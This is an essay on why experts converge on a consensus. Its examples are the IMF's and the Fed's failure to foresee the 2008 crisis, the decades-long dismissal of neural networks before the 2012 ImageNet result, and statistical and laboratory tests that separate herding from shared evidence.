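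Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, put more weight on economic theory. They found that the committee generally interpreted awkward facts positively. In their view, its members understood the economy through macroeconomics, which made it hard to connect foreclosures, mortgage securities and the wider economy. An earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used software to sort the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 by topic and found that members discussed the different parts of the crisis separately. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, they showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious economic meltdown was under way.

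If Fligstein and colleagues are right, people with the same training could each have missed the connection without following anyone else. They would resemble Dietrich and List's jurors, except that they shared a way of interpreting the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

### Explanations other than herding

Shared training can't fully explain why the IMF missed the crisis. In their official reply to the evaluation, IMF staff pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, missed it too. The experts the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities. The staff also objected that "groupthink", the evaluators' word for the problem, is "as much a description as an explanation". They thought that colleagues had considered contrary views but misjudged them against the much larger body of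 mainstream evidence. That would be an ordinary mistake rather than herding, provided the mainstream evidence came from many separate sources.

Before the 2008 crisis, IMF staff relied largely on American, British and European officials' assessments of their own banks, because the officials had confidential data and many more specialists. This was sensible, but the officials were themselves relying on others. Greenspan told Congress in 2008 that banks' loan officers had known far more about the risks than even the Fed's best regulator, and that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders. Banks and investors relied heavily on credit ratings, and the rating agencies assumed that mortgage defaults would remain as unconnected as they had been in the past. An observer could have counted the IMF, the regulators, the banks and the rating agencies as four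 separate expert judgments that the system was safe, when much of their confidence came from the same run of good years.

Whether this deference amounted to herding depends on what the economists were deferring about. IMF economists had good reason to trust regulators on whether a particular bank was solvent, but less reason to trust them on whether financial innovation was safe in general, because the IMF's own financial reports had raised doubts about it.

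The crisis was also hard to foresee. The evaluators accepted that nobody could have predicted its timing, and IMF staff said they had lacked data on the lightly regulated firms where much of the risk had built up. The evaluators replied that in April 2008 the IMF estimated losses of up to $1 trillion without getting any additional data. A single crisis doesn't show that experts were wrong to call one unlikely, since events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. But if the IMF couldn't tell whether the American system was safe, it shouldn't have recommended it to others, as it did when it praised American regulators for their light touch and noted that Canada's conservative banks earned much less than American ones.

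### Dissent that changed nothing

Quite a few people inside the two institutions did object, and their objections are on record.

| Date | Who objected | Objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2005 | An IMF board member | The good news was "the calm before the storm" | The next forecasts were equally cheerful |
| June 2005 | Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed | His supervisors thought housing in parts of Florida was "an accident waiting to happen" | The committee ended its discussion reassured |
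| 2006 | A team of IMF financial experts | Falling house prices could spread losses through mortgage securities to banks | Nobody followed up their paper |
| December 2006 | Susan Bies, Fed governor | Many mortgage securities carried "much more risk" than investors realised | Bernanke summed up that most members saw weakness in only part of the economy |
| 2007 | An IMF board member | Iceland was working like a hedge fund | The IMF's Iceland team went about six months without a head |

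Doubters at the IMF and the Fed stated their doubts and gave reasons, whereas a pure information cascade would have kept those doubts hidden. Official confidence also lasted until borrowers began to default in large numbers, although a cascade should break easily once contrary evidence comes into the open.

A reputational cascade could explain the caution of IMF staff who wrote about powerful governments and depended on their managers for promotion. It does not explain what happened at the Fed, where senior policymakers voiced their worries in front of the chairman and Golub and colleagues report no sign that anyone suffered for it. The policymakers' disagreement seems to have had little effect.

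The IMF's 2006 financial report presented a misleading consensus that financial innovation was making banks and the wider system "more resilient". The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that this conclusion had failed to convince most of the staff who reviewed it, the IMF's top managers and many members of its board. The IMF published it anyway, and outside readers had no way of knowing how many of the IMF's own experts doubted the conclusion.

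## Asking whether the rival view got a test: neural networks before deep learning

The doubters at the IMF and the Fed mainly needed people to listen. Scientists who reject a consensus usually also need money, equipment and students to show that their own approach works. If the majority controls all of these, the rival approach may fail only because nobody has properly tried it. A critic therefore asks what test would have settled the dispute, when someone could first have run it, and who decided whether to pay for it.

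From the late 1960s until about 2012, apart from a revival in the late 1980s, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a poor way to build intelligent machines. For the first half of that period they preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so the dismissal was wrong, but it is harder to say whether it was also unreasonable.

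### What a neural network does

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A training procedure presents examples and adjusts the weights when the network gets one wrong, so programmers don't write rules for the task.

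The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Navy, announced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958. His first machine had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. The connections from the sensors to the intermediate units were fixed, so training could change only the weights between the intermediate and output units.

The publicity for the perceptron went far beyond what Rosenblatt had demonstrated. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt had shown a simulated perceptron that learned whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, shows that Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work,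 where he wrote in 1962 that the simple perceptron could not recognise a square as the same shape once it had moved to a different part of the field of view.

### Why one layer cannot compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the task of answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit receives the two inputs with weights *a* and *b*, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To be right every time, it must meet four conditions:

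- neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ *t*
- only the first on, answer yes: *a* > *t*
- only the second on, answer yes: *b* > *t*
- both on, answer no: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Under the first condition, *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, and *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

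Adding one unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In Olazaran's example, each input that is on adds 1 to the output unit's total. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the total. The output unit switches on if the total exceeds 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Added by the inputs | Added by the hidden unit | Total | Answer |
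|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | No |

Researchers knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could do this. They could set the weights by hand for a small problem, but had no good method for training them.

### The theorem and the guess

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked together at MIT, asked how many sensors a perceptron's fixed intermediate units would need to cover for different tasks. They proved that to compute parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, at least one intermediate unit must receive signals from every sensor, however many there are. XOR is parity with two sensors. A perceptron can compute it if one intermediate unit receives signals from both, although people often say the book proved that it can't. In Rosenblatt's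 machine, no unit received signals from more than 40 of the 400 sensors.

They also studied whether a perceptron could tell if a figure was in one piece. Their proof for units that each cover a small area resembles the XOR argument. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that altering either end alone would join them, but altering both ends would leave two pieces. For the perceptron to classify the singly altered figures correctly, each alteration alone must add enough to the total to change the answer to "connected". No unit covers both ends, so making both alterations adds both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly answers "connected".

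These theorems are still true, but they apply to networks with one trainable layer. For networks with more trainable layers, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that testing this judgement was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, which is harsh given that Minsky and Papert labelled it as a guess. Much of the field made the bigger mistake of reading it as part of the proof.

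Minsky and Papert were partly to blame for this. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". Papert gave a different account in *One AI or Many?* (1988), after neural networks had come back into fashion. He wrote that he and Minsky had "demonstrated something much less" than the failure of neural networks in general, and blamed the culture of AI for taking their work as proof of it.

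Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review of the book. He wrote that perceptron researchers had only ever considered the single-layer machine a "temporary handhold", and that the potential of more complex machines was mostly unexplored. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so failing at parity was a strange reason to reject a model of human perception.

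### The first neglect

The decline had begun before the book came out. Olazaran describes three main American projects, all of which had tried and failed to find a good way to train networks with more than one layer. Bernard Widrow's group moved on to antennas and signal filters, where its techniques worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and began building a robot with symbolic AI. These researchers had good reason to want neural networks to succeed, so their difficulties were evidence against the methods of the day. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons in 1969, and he died in a boating accident two years later.

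Money was short, partly for reasons that had nothing to do with Minsky and Papert. Two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, told Olazaran that it could not fund the large machine Rosenblatt wanted. Its grants were about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. One of the officials thought a larger machine would have been "pointless" anyway, and the other said that Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Rosenblatt also could not get a security clearance because he had been involved in the peace movement. From 1970, Congress required military research to have a direct military use.

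But the symbolic side was also competing for the money. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to make progress, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what the machines could do. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funding and effort wasted. Symbolic researchers at ARPA-funded centres also controlled most of the access to computers.

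They had some control over publication too. The editors of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, left out work on neural networks because its progress was "barely discernible", and admitted their bias. In 1973 the field's main conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the task neural networks were supposed to be best at. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

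Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that *Perceptrons* came to count as a refutation of the whole approach because symbolic AI had gained control of resources and authority. He documents that control well, but he belongs to a school of sociology that refuses to explain how a scientific dispute ended by saying that one side had the better technical case. His conclusion therefore doesn't show whether the doubters had the better case. He also did his American interviews in 1989, when neural network researchers had been vindicated and had reason to remember their opponents as unfair. The editors' preface and the funding officials' accounts are less open to that objection.

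### How neglect protects a belief

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed among the evidence for their approach "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. By then neural network research, the main competitor, had lost most of its funding and researchers. Its lack of progress made the symbolic approach look stronger, which gave funders and students another reason to avoid neural networks.

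Suppose a funder in 1970 gave neural networks a 20% chance of being a good approach, and thought that if they were, a well-funded programme would have a 50% chance of showing it within ten years. Ten years without success from such a programme should have lowered the 20% to about 11%. If the field had so little funding that its chance of showing it was only 5%, the 20% should have fallen only to about 19%. It would have been a mistake to read much into the lack of results, because hardly anyone was trying to get them. The analysts of Iraq's weapons made the opposite mistake when they refused to learn from inspections that had taken place.

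This does not mean funders should have supported neural networks generously. They can't pay for every idea, and most abandoned approaches probably deserved to be abandoned. Historians study neural networks because they later succeeded, and few people write about the ideas that had equally loyal supporters and never worked. But a funder who stops paying for an approach should not then count the lack of new results as evidence against it, and a critic can ask whether people who dismiss AI risk have made the same mistake.

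### Who kept the work going

Research on neural networks continued through the 1970s mainly outside American AI. Olazaran lists researchers in Britain, Germany, Finland and Japan, and a few in the United States. Many of them studied the brain or human memory. They could publish for neuroscientists and psychologists, so they did not need the approval of the AI researchers who had rejected neural networks.

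The revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually left the answer unchanged and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. With units whose output rises smoothly, backpropagation can work backwards from the error at the output, calculate how much each weight contributed, and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

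One of the first networks trained this way learned XOR. Papert was unimpressed that it needed 2,232 rounds of training for a task with four possible inputs. His criticism of the speed was fair, but the experiment showed that hidden units could be trained, which Minsky and Papert had doubted.

The second period of neglect began in the mid-1990s, after the new networks had also fallen short of their supporters' promises. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, proved very difficult to train. Many researchers concluded that the task was too hard. In computer vision, most experts preferred to hand-design the features a program should look for, such as patterns of edges and colours.

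In about 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the stated reason was that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Better results could not have answered that objection. But this is one rejection, described by allies of the rejected side, so it is weak evidence of how often such papers were turned down. Measuring that would require comparing the acceptance rates of papers that reported similar results with different methods.

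Some funders were more patient. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme, led by Hinton at the University of Toronto, that brought together researchers who still believed in neural networks. The programme cost very little compared with later spending on neural networks.

### The 2012 contest

The test that changed most people's minds was an annual contest in recognising photographs. Organisers supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses about every test image, and it made an error if none was right. The judges ranked entries by error rate, so it didn't matter whether anyone found the winning method insightful.

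Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight trained layers and 60 million weights. ImageNet, which ran the contest, published these results:

| Team | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | Neural network | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied images only | Neural network | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Hand-designed features | 27.0% |
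| Xerox and INRIA | Hand-designed features | 27.1% |

Even without the extra images, the network was almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. ImageNet's later analysis found that it beat the Tokyo team in nearly all categories. The three teams behind it were within one point of one another, and all used the same technique for summarising an image. An observer who concluded from their similar scores that nothing could do much better would have been wrong.

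Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the computer vision community switched to deep neural networks "over the next year or two". ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists several such networks among the entries to the 2013 contest. The Toronto team had published its code, so other researchers could check the method themselves. By 2015 further improvements had cut the error rate to about a third of the 2012 figure.

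### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers an explanation for the long neglect that doesn't depend on herding. Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that could be done in parallel, but ordinary processors carry out instructions more or less one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel. Symbolic AI ran well on ordinary processors, and its programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers wanted them.

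Graphics chips finally helped, because although manufacturers had developed them for video games, they were also good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

The winning network of 2012 trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Hooker writes that processor performance grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. On hardware a thousand times slower, the same training would have taken about 15 years. The training images did not exist either. Until shortly before the contest, most collections of labelled photographs held only tens of thousands of images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call the large ImageNet collection "the essential missing ingredient". A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*,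 a LessWrong essay, adds that special chips for neural networks would probably have been unaffordable twenty years earlier.

So nobody could have run the 2012 test in 1970 or even 1995, whatever experts believed. Researchers who saw neural networks lose to other methods were correctly interpreting the evidence they shared, and could have reached the same view without copying one another. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

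Her explanation does not fully excuse the experts. If neural networks did badly because the computers were unsuitable, their results showed only what the approach could do at the time. Hardware also depends partly on opinion, because companies design chips for methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could now favour transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, over alternatives that might turn out better.

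### What it was reasonable to doubt

In 1969 it was reasonable to think that neural networks were not worth a large investment. The theorems were correct, three capable groups had failed to train deeper networks, and the Navy had promised far too much. It was also reasonable for a computer vision researcher in 2005 to use hand-designed features, which worked better on the data available.

Treating the question of deeper networks as closed was unreasonable, and it is a fairly clear case of early closure. Minsky and Papert had said that somebody should test their guess. The first step, training a network of a few units on XOR for 2,232 rounds, would have taken perhaps a few hundred thousand arithmetic steps, which a large computer of the 1960s could have finished in minutes. Hooker dates the earliest version of backpropagation to 1963, though somebody still had to think of using it for this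 purpose. Slow computers therefore don't explain why the method took until 1986 to catch on. The delay was probably due to a shortage of people working on the problem.

It is less certain how much of this was herding, because the record shows that symbolic researchers had the money and the platforms but doesn't show how many of their colleagues had studied the proofs and how many had simply accepted the verdict. The case against the reviewers of LeCun's paper is simpler. If the account of their reasons is accurate, they rejected the paper for its method, although by then a neural network could read handwritten digits with an error rate below 0.3%, close to human performance.

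## Testing whether experts copied one another or read the same evidence

Nobody knows how many AI researchers studied Minsky and Papert's proofs before dismissing neural networks, and how many relied on a colleague's word. Historical records rarely answer such questions, so economists and physicists have looked for signs of copying in the opinions themselves, and experimenters have tried to produce it in a laboratory. Copying and shared evidence both make experts agree, and some tests can hardly distinguish the two. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

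| Test | What it needs | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare experts' disagreement with their error | Forecasts and outcomes | An event that surprised everyone |
| Compare their disagreement with the amount chance should produce | Samples or measurements with a known margin of error | Shared methods |
| Check on which side of the outcome forecasts fall | Many forecasts, their outcomes, and the consensus at the time | Careless forecasting |
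| Trace citations | Every relevant publication | Authors who checked the evidence themselves but cited someone else |
| Control who knows what in a laboratory | Volunteers and an artificial question | Differences between volunteers and working experts |

### Disagreement compared with error

Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied profit forecasts for about 2,800 American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The analysts' typical error was 3 to 10 times their typical disagreement with one another, and about 40 times for the full set of American companies. Guedj and Bouchaud concluded that only a "copy-cat mechanism" could explain this. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, also assume that error and disagreement should be about equal if analysts use their own information.

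Guedj and Bouchaud considered whether competent analysts might agree because they all had the same information. They rejected this explanation because the errors were so large. They argued that such large errors meant the information was ambiguous, and that independent analysts would have read it in different ways. But clear information can still leave out what matters most. If a factory burns down in July, every analyst who made an honest forecast in January will be wrong by about the same amount.

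Suppose each forecast equals the company's true profit plus an error shared by all its analysts and an error unique to each analyst. Across many companies, the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 and the individual error a standard deviation of 1. Analysts of the same company differ only in their individual errors, so their disagreement is 1, while their typical total error is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The ratio of error to disagreement is therefore about 3.2, even though no analyst has seen another's forecast. If the shared error had a standard deviation of 10, the ratio would be about 10.

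A ratio near 1 requires independent errors, and thinking for themselves is not enough to give analysts independent errors when they forecast the same event. Guedj and Bouchaud also found that analysts disagreed less as the announcement of profits approached, but that would happen even without copying, as companies released more information. In their data, forecasts made a year ahead were no more accurate than assuming that profits would stay the same, which suggests that the analysts had little to go on.

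### Polls that agree too well

The comparison works better when chance alone should produce a known amount of disagreement, as in election polls. If two candidates are tied and a pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters, the lead in the poll has a standard error of 2 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.2 percentage points. About 57% of such polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less.

The forecaster Nate Silver made this calculation for swing-state polls shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, and Hot Air's *Nate Silver Pollsters Are Rigging Their Numbers* (2024) quotes the result. Given the polls' sample sizes, Silver expected 55% of them, or about 137 of 249, to fall within 2.5 points of a tie even if every state was tied. The actual number was 193, or almost 80%. If the polls were independent, the odds against so many close results were 9.5 trillion to one. Silver concluded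 that pollsters were adjusting their numbers to match one another.

The calculation shows that the polls were not independent, simple random samples. Pollsters would readily admit this, because they weight their samples. If too many Democrats answer the phone, each Democrat counts for less. In *Herding, or judgment?*, Wang (2024) simulated an electorate that was 45% Democratic-leaning, 45% Republican-leaning and 10% independent. Nine in ten partisans voted for their own party, and independents split evenly. When Wang weighted each sample to match the known 45-45-10 split, the polls' results moved closer together, although no simulated pollster had looked at another's results.

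In Wang's example, weighting removes the chance variation in how many Democrats and Republicans answer, leaving only the variation in how people within each group vote. The standard error of the lead falls from 3.2 points to about 2.1. In a tied race, about 78% of polls of 1,000 people would show a lead of 2.5 points or less, which is the share Silver found. The match is partly a coincidence, because Wang invented the proportions and real polls varied in size and method. But the example shows that a result with apparent odds of trillions to one against it can be unremarkable once ordinary weighting is taken into account.

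The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, later tested for herding and found no evidence of it, according to its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025). The likelier cause of the polls' agreement was that more pollsters had used political information, such as how people had voted before, to choose and weight their samples. The agreement still isn't reassuring, because pollsters who weight in the same way can all be wrong in the same direction.

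Weighting also gives pollsters a way to herd. A pollster could try several reasonable weightings and publish the one closest to other polls' results. To detect that, an investigator would need the raw interviews and a record of how the pollster had planned to weight them. Even without that evidence, very close agreement can be suspicious. The leads in ten unweighted polls of 1,000 people should span about ten points, twice the span of one candidate's share. If the polls were weighted as in Wang's example, the leads should span about six points. Weighting of that kind would not explain ten leads that all fell within two points of each other.

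Measurements in physics allow a similar check, because they are published with a margin of error and later work shows how far off they were. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with more accurate modern values and found that the margins had regularly been too narrow. Four measurements of the speed of light published between 1928 and 1941 all fell between 299,768 and 299,778 kilometres per second. The true figure is about 299,792, so all four were too low, and by more than they differed from one another.

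Physicists may have looked harder for mistakes when a result differed from the accepted value, and stopped looking when it matched. That would be herding, even if every correction was a real improvement. But three of the four measurements used the same kind of electrical shutter, so a shared equipment fault could also have shifted their results in the same direction. Many physicists now guard against selective checking by hiding the final number from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data.

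### Which side of the outcome forecasts fall on

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that allows for surprises common to all analysts. Suppose an analyst privately expects a profit of $1.20 a share, but the consensus is $1.00, so she publishes $1.10 to avoid standing out. Her private estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, so the lower figure she published is more likely to be too low than too high. If she had privately expected $0.80 and published $0.90, the published figure would more likely have been too high.

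A forecast above the consensus overshoots if it also turns out to be above the actual profit. A forecast below the consensus overshoots if it also turns out to be below the actual profit. Honest forecasts should overshoot half the time, and forecasts shaded towards the consensus less than half the time. The researchers calculate the rate separately for forecasts above and below the consensus, and then average the two. Here is how 100 forecasts might turn out:

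| How analysts behave | Overshoots among 60 forecasts above the consensus | Overshoots among 40 forecasts below it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish their honest estimates | 30 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 50% |
| Shade towards the consensus | 24 (40%) | 16 (40%) | 40% |
| Exaggerate their differences from it | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) | 60% |
| Publish honest estimates, then bad news surprises everyone | 48 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 50% |

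Bad news makes most of the high forecasts too high, but it also keeps most of the low ones from being too low, and the two effects roughly cancel. This is the test's advantage over comparing disagreement with error. However, the test needs a lot of data. With 100 honest forecasts about unrelated companies, the average would still be 10 percentage points or more from 50% by luck about one time in twenty.

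The test detects only deference that goes further than the evidence warrants. An analyst who gives her colleagues' forecasts the right weight and publishes her best estimate will still overshoot the actual result half the time, so the test would miss a purely rational information cascade.

Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite of herding. Analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus in the direction of their own information. They may have had good reason to. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) describes a contest model in which the most accurate forecasters share a prize. An unusual forecast is less likely to win, but if it does, fewer winners share the prize, so contestants rely too heavily on their private information.

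Other researchers have reached different conclusions about analysts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. They inferred that investors expect analysts to herd and so give more weight to those who don't. This evidence is indirect, since a recommendation that departs from the consensus may also contain more news. Gualdi and De Martino cite a 2006 estimate that about 75% of analysts tend to herd and about 10% do the opposite.

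*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) tested for herding using mergers between brokerage firms, which reduce the number of analysts who follow a company. According to the theory behind the study, analysts who have an incentive to herd agree more closely when there are more of them, so their forecasts should spread out after a merger. The study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts followed before the merger. Mergers are a good test because analysts don't arrange them to suit their forecasts, but the conclusion depends on the theory being right.

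### How carelessness can look like herding

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that several standard tests can give wrong results when forecasters make careless mistakes. Suppose everyone's best estimate of inflation is 2%, but one forecaster writes 2.5% by mistake. That forecast is above the consensus only because of the mistake, so it will probably turn out too high, and Bernhardt and colleagues' test would count this as evidence of exaggeration. Next quarter the forecaster corrects the mistake and returns to 2%. Another common test checks whether forecasters who differed from the consensus later revise towards it. That test would count the correction as herding, even though the forecaster ignored everyone else throughout.

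Clements found contradictory results in a long-running American survey of professional forecasters. For inflation, a test based on forecast revisions suggested that about 60% of them herded, while a version of Bernhardt and colleagues' test suggested that about half exaggerated their differences. He concluded that neither result was good evidence that forecasters were reacting to one another, since independent mistakes would produce both.

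In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, published by the European Central Bank, Allayioti and Garratt found the same pattern in forecasts of nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. About 77% of forecasters overshot more than half the time, which suggests exaggeration. Yet nearly nine out of ten revision-based tests suggested herding. That share fell to less than half when the researchers assumed, more realistically, that forecasters knew only an earlier consensus. Allayioti and Garratt think the forecasters differed mostly because of their own views and mistakes, with some tendency to exaggerate.

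Clements's point also weakens the original finding that analysts do the opposite of herding. Careless mistakes raise the overshooting rate and shading towards the consensus lowers it, so analysts who do both could have a rate above or below 50%. A rate clearly below 50% is therefore fairly good evidence of herding, but a rate above 50% doesn't rule it out.

### Tracing citations

Researchers can see some copying directly in citations, instead of inferring it from results with statistical tests. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. He mapped 675 citations about this belief among 242 papers. Much of the belief's apparent support came from papers that cited others without adding data. Of the citations to the early experiments, 94%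 went to four papers that supported the belief, and 6% went to six papers whose results weakened or contradicted it.

Greenberg used citation tracing to show how a few experiments had come to look like a large body of evidence, and Leng later did the same for trials of dietary fat. The method requires the whole relevant literature, including uncited papers, and someone has to read each paper to see whether it contains new data. It also can't show why an author believed something, because a researcher may examine the original data carefully and then cite a convenient review.

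Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct claims, because two people who check the same source separately are unlikely to make the same arbitrary error. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the CIA's wrong figure for the thickness of a centrifuge tube. If the figure had been correct, the match would not have shown whether the agency had copied it or looked it up.

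### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems because they decide what each person knows. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an experiment in which volunteers guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A were light, and two-thirds of the balls in urn B were dark. Each volunteer privately saw one ball, then announced a guess that later volunteers could hear. Volunteers earned money for correct guesses.

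A third volunteer who has heard two guesses of A should say A even after seeing a dark ball, like Carol in the cascade model. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. The experimenters could be sure of this because they knew which volunteers had made a guess that didn't match their own ball.

Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 experiments of this kind in 2010. Volunteers would have earned the most money by abandoning their own evidence as soon as it was more likely than not to be misleading. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was misleading were greater than two to one. When following others was the better choice, they did it less than half the time. Cascades do happen, but the volunteers generally deferred to others too little, which is the opposite of what critics mean by herding.

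These experiments don't show that experts rarely herd. The volunteers were mostly students, and nobody's career depended on agreeing with the others. The experiments tested whether people rely too much on others for information, but not whether they conform for fear of standing apart. Volunteers were also told exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, whereas a doctor who hears that five specialists recommend a diet doesn't know whether they read five different trials or all read the same one.

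### How many opinions a consensus is worth

An outsider who cannot tell why experts agree can still ask how much information their agreement provides. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, this effective number of opinions can be calculated in a few lines.

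Suppose the errors of *n* experts all have the same variance *V* (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*.

- The variance of the average of their errors is *V*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.
- If *m* experts had independent errors, the variance of their average would be *V* / *m*.
- The two are equal when *m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

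| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group of experts whose errors have a correlation of *r* is never worth more than 1/*r* independent experts, however large the group is. At a correlation of 0.3, adding 900 experts to the first 100 makes almost no difference. Adding one equally competent expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the equivalent number of independent experts from about 3.3 to 4.3. Finding someone with different evidence or methods is therefore usually better than surveying more people in the same field.

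The formula measures correlation, not its cause. The correlation could be 0.3 because the experts copied one another, because they all read the same misleading study, or because they learned the same method from the same textbook. In each case, it should reduce trust in the consensus by the same amount. The cause matters when deciding whether to blame the experts and what to do next. Secret ballots might help if experts are afraid to disagree, but they wouldn't correct for a misleading study that everyone has read.

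Guedj and Bouchaud's ratio of error to disagreement is more useful for estimating how strongly analysts' errors are correlated than for testing whether they copied one another. In the example with a common error of 3 and an individual error of 1, the correlation between two analysts' errors is 9/10. Real analysts' errors were 3 to 10 times as large as their disagreement, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 to 0.99. If so, the 11 or so analysts who followed a typical American company together provided little more information than one analyst would have.

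The relevant correlation, *r*, is between experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts can agree because they are all nearly right, as astronomers are about the date of the next eclipse. Estimating *r* requires many past questions that the experts answered before the truth was known. For a question that is still unsettled, any value of *r* is a guess based on how the same experts did on other questions.

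### When experts give only a verdict

Experts often answer a single yes-or-no question whose outcome is decades away or may never be known. Without an outcome, nobody can calculate an error or an overshooting rate. Experts can also vote unanimously and still disagree widely, because someone who thinks a claim is 55% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely will both vote yes. Asking for probabilities can reveal this disagreement, as it does with forecasts of AI catastrophe. But there is usually no known margin of error to compare the spread with, and even a wide spread doesn't rule out herding, since experts can form two camps and copy only within their own.

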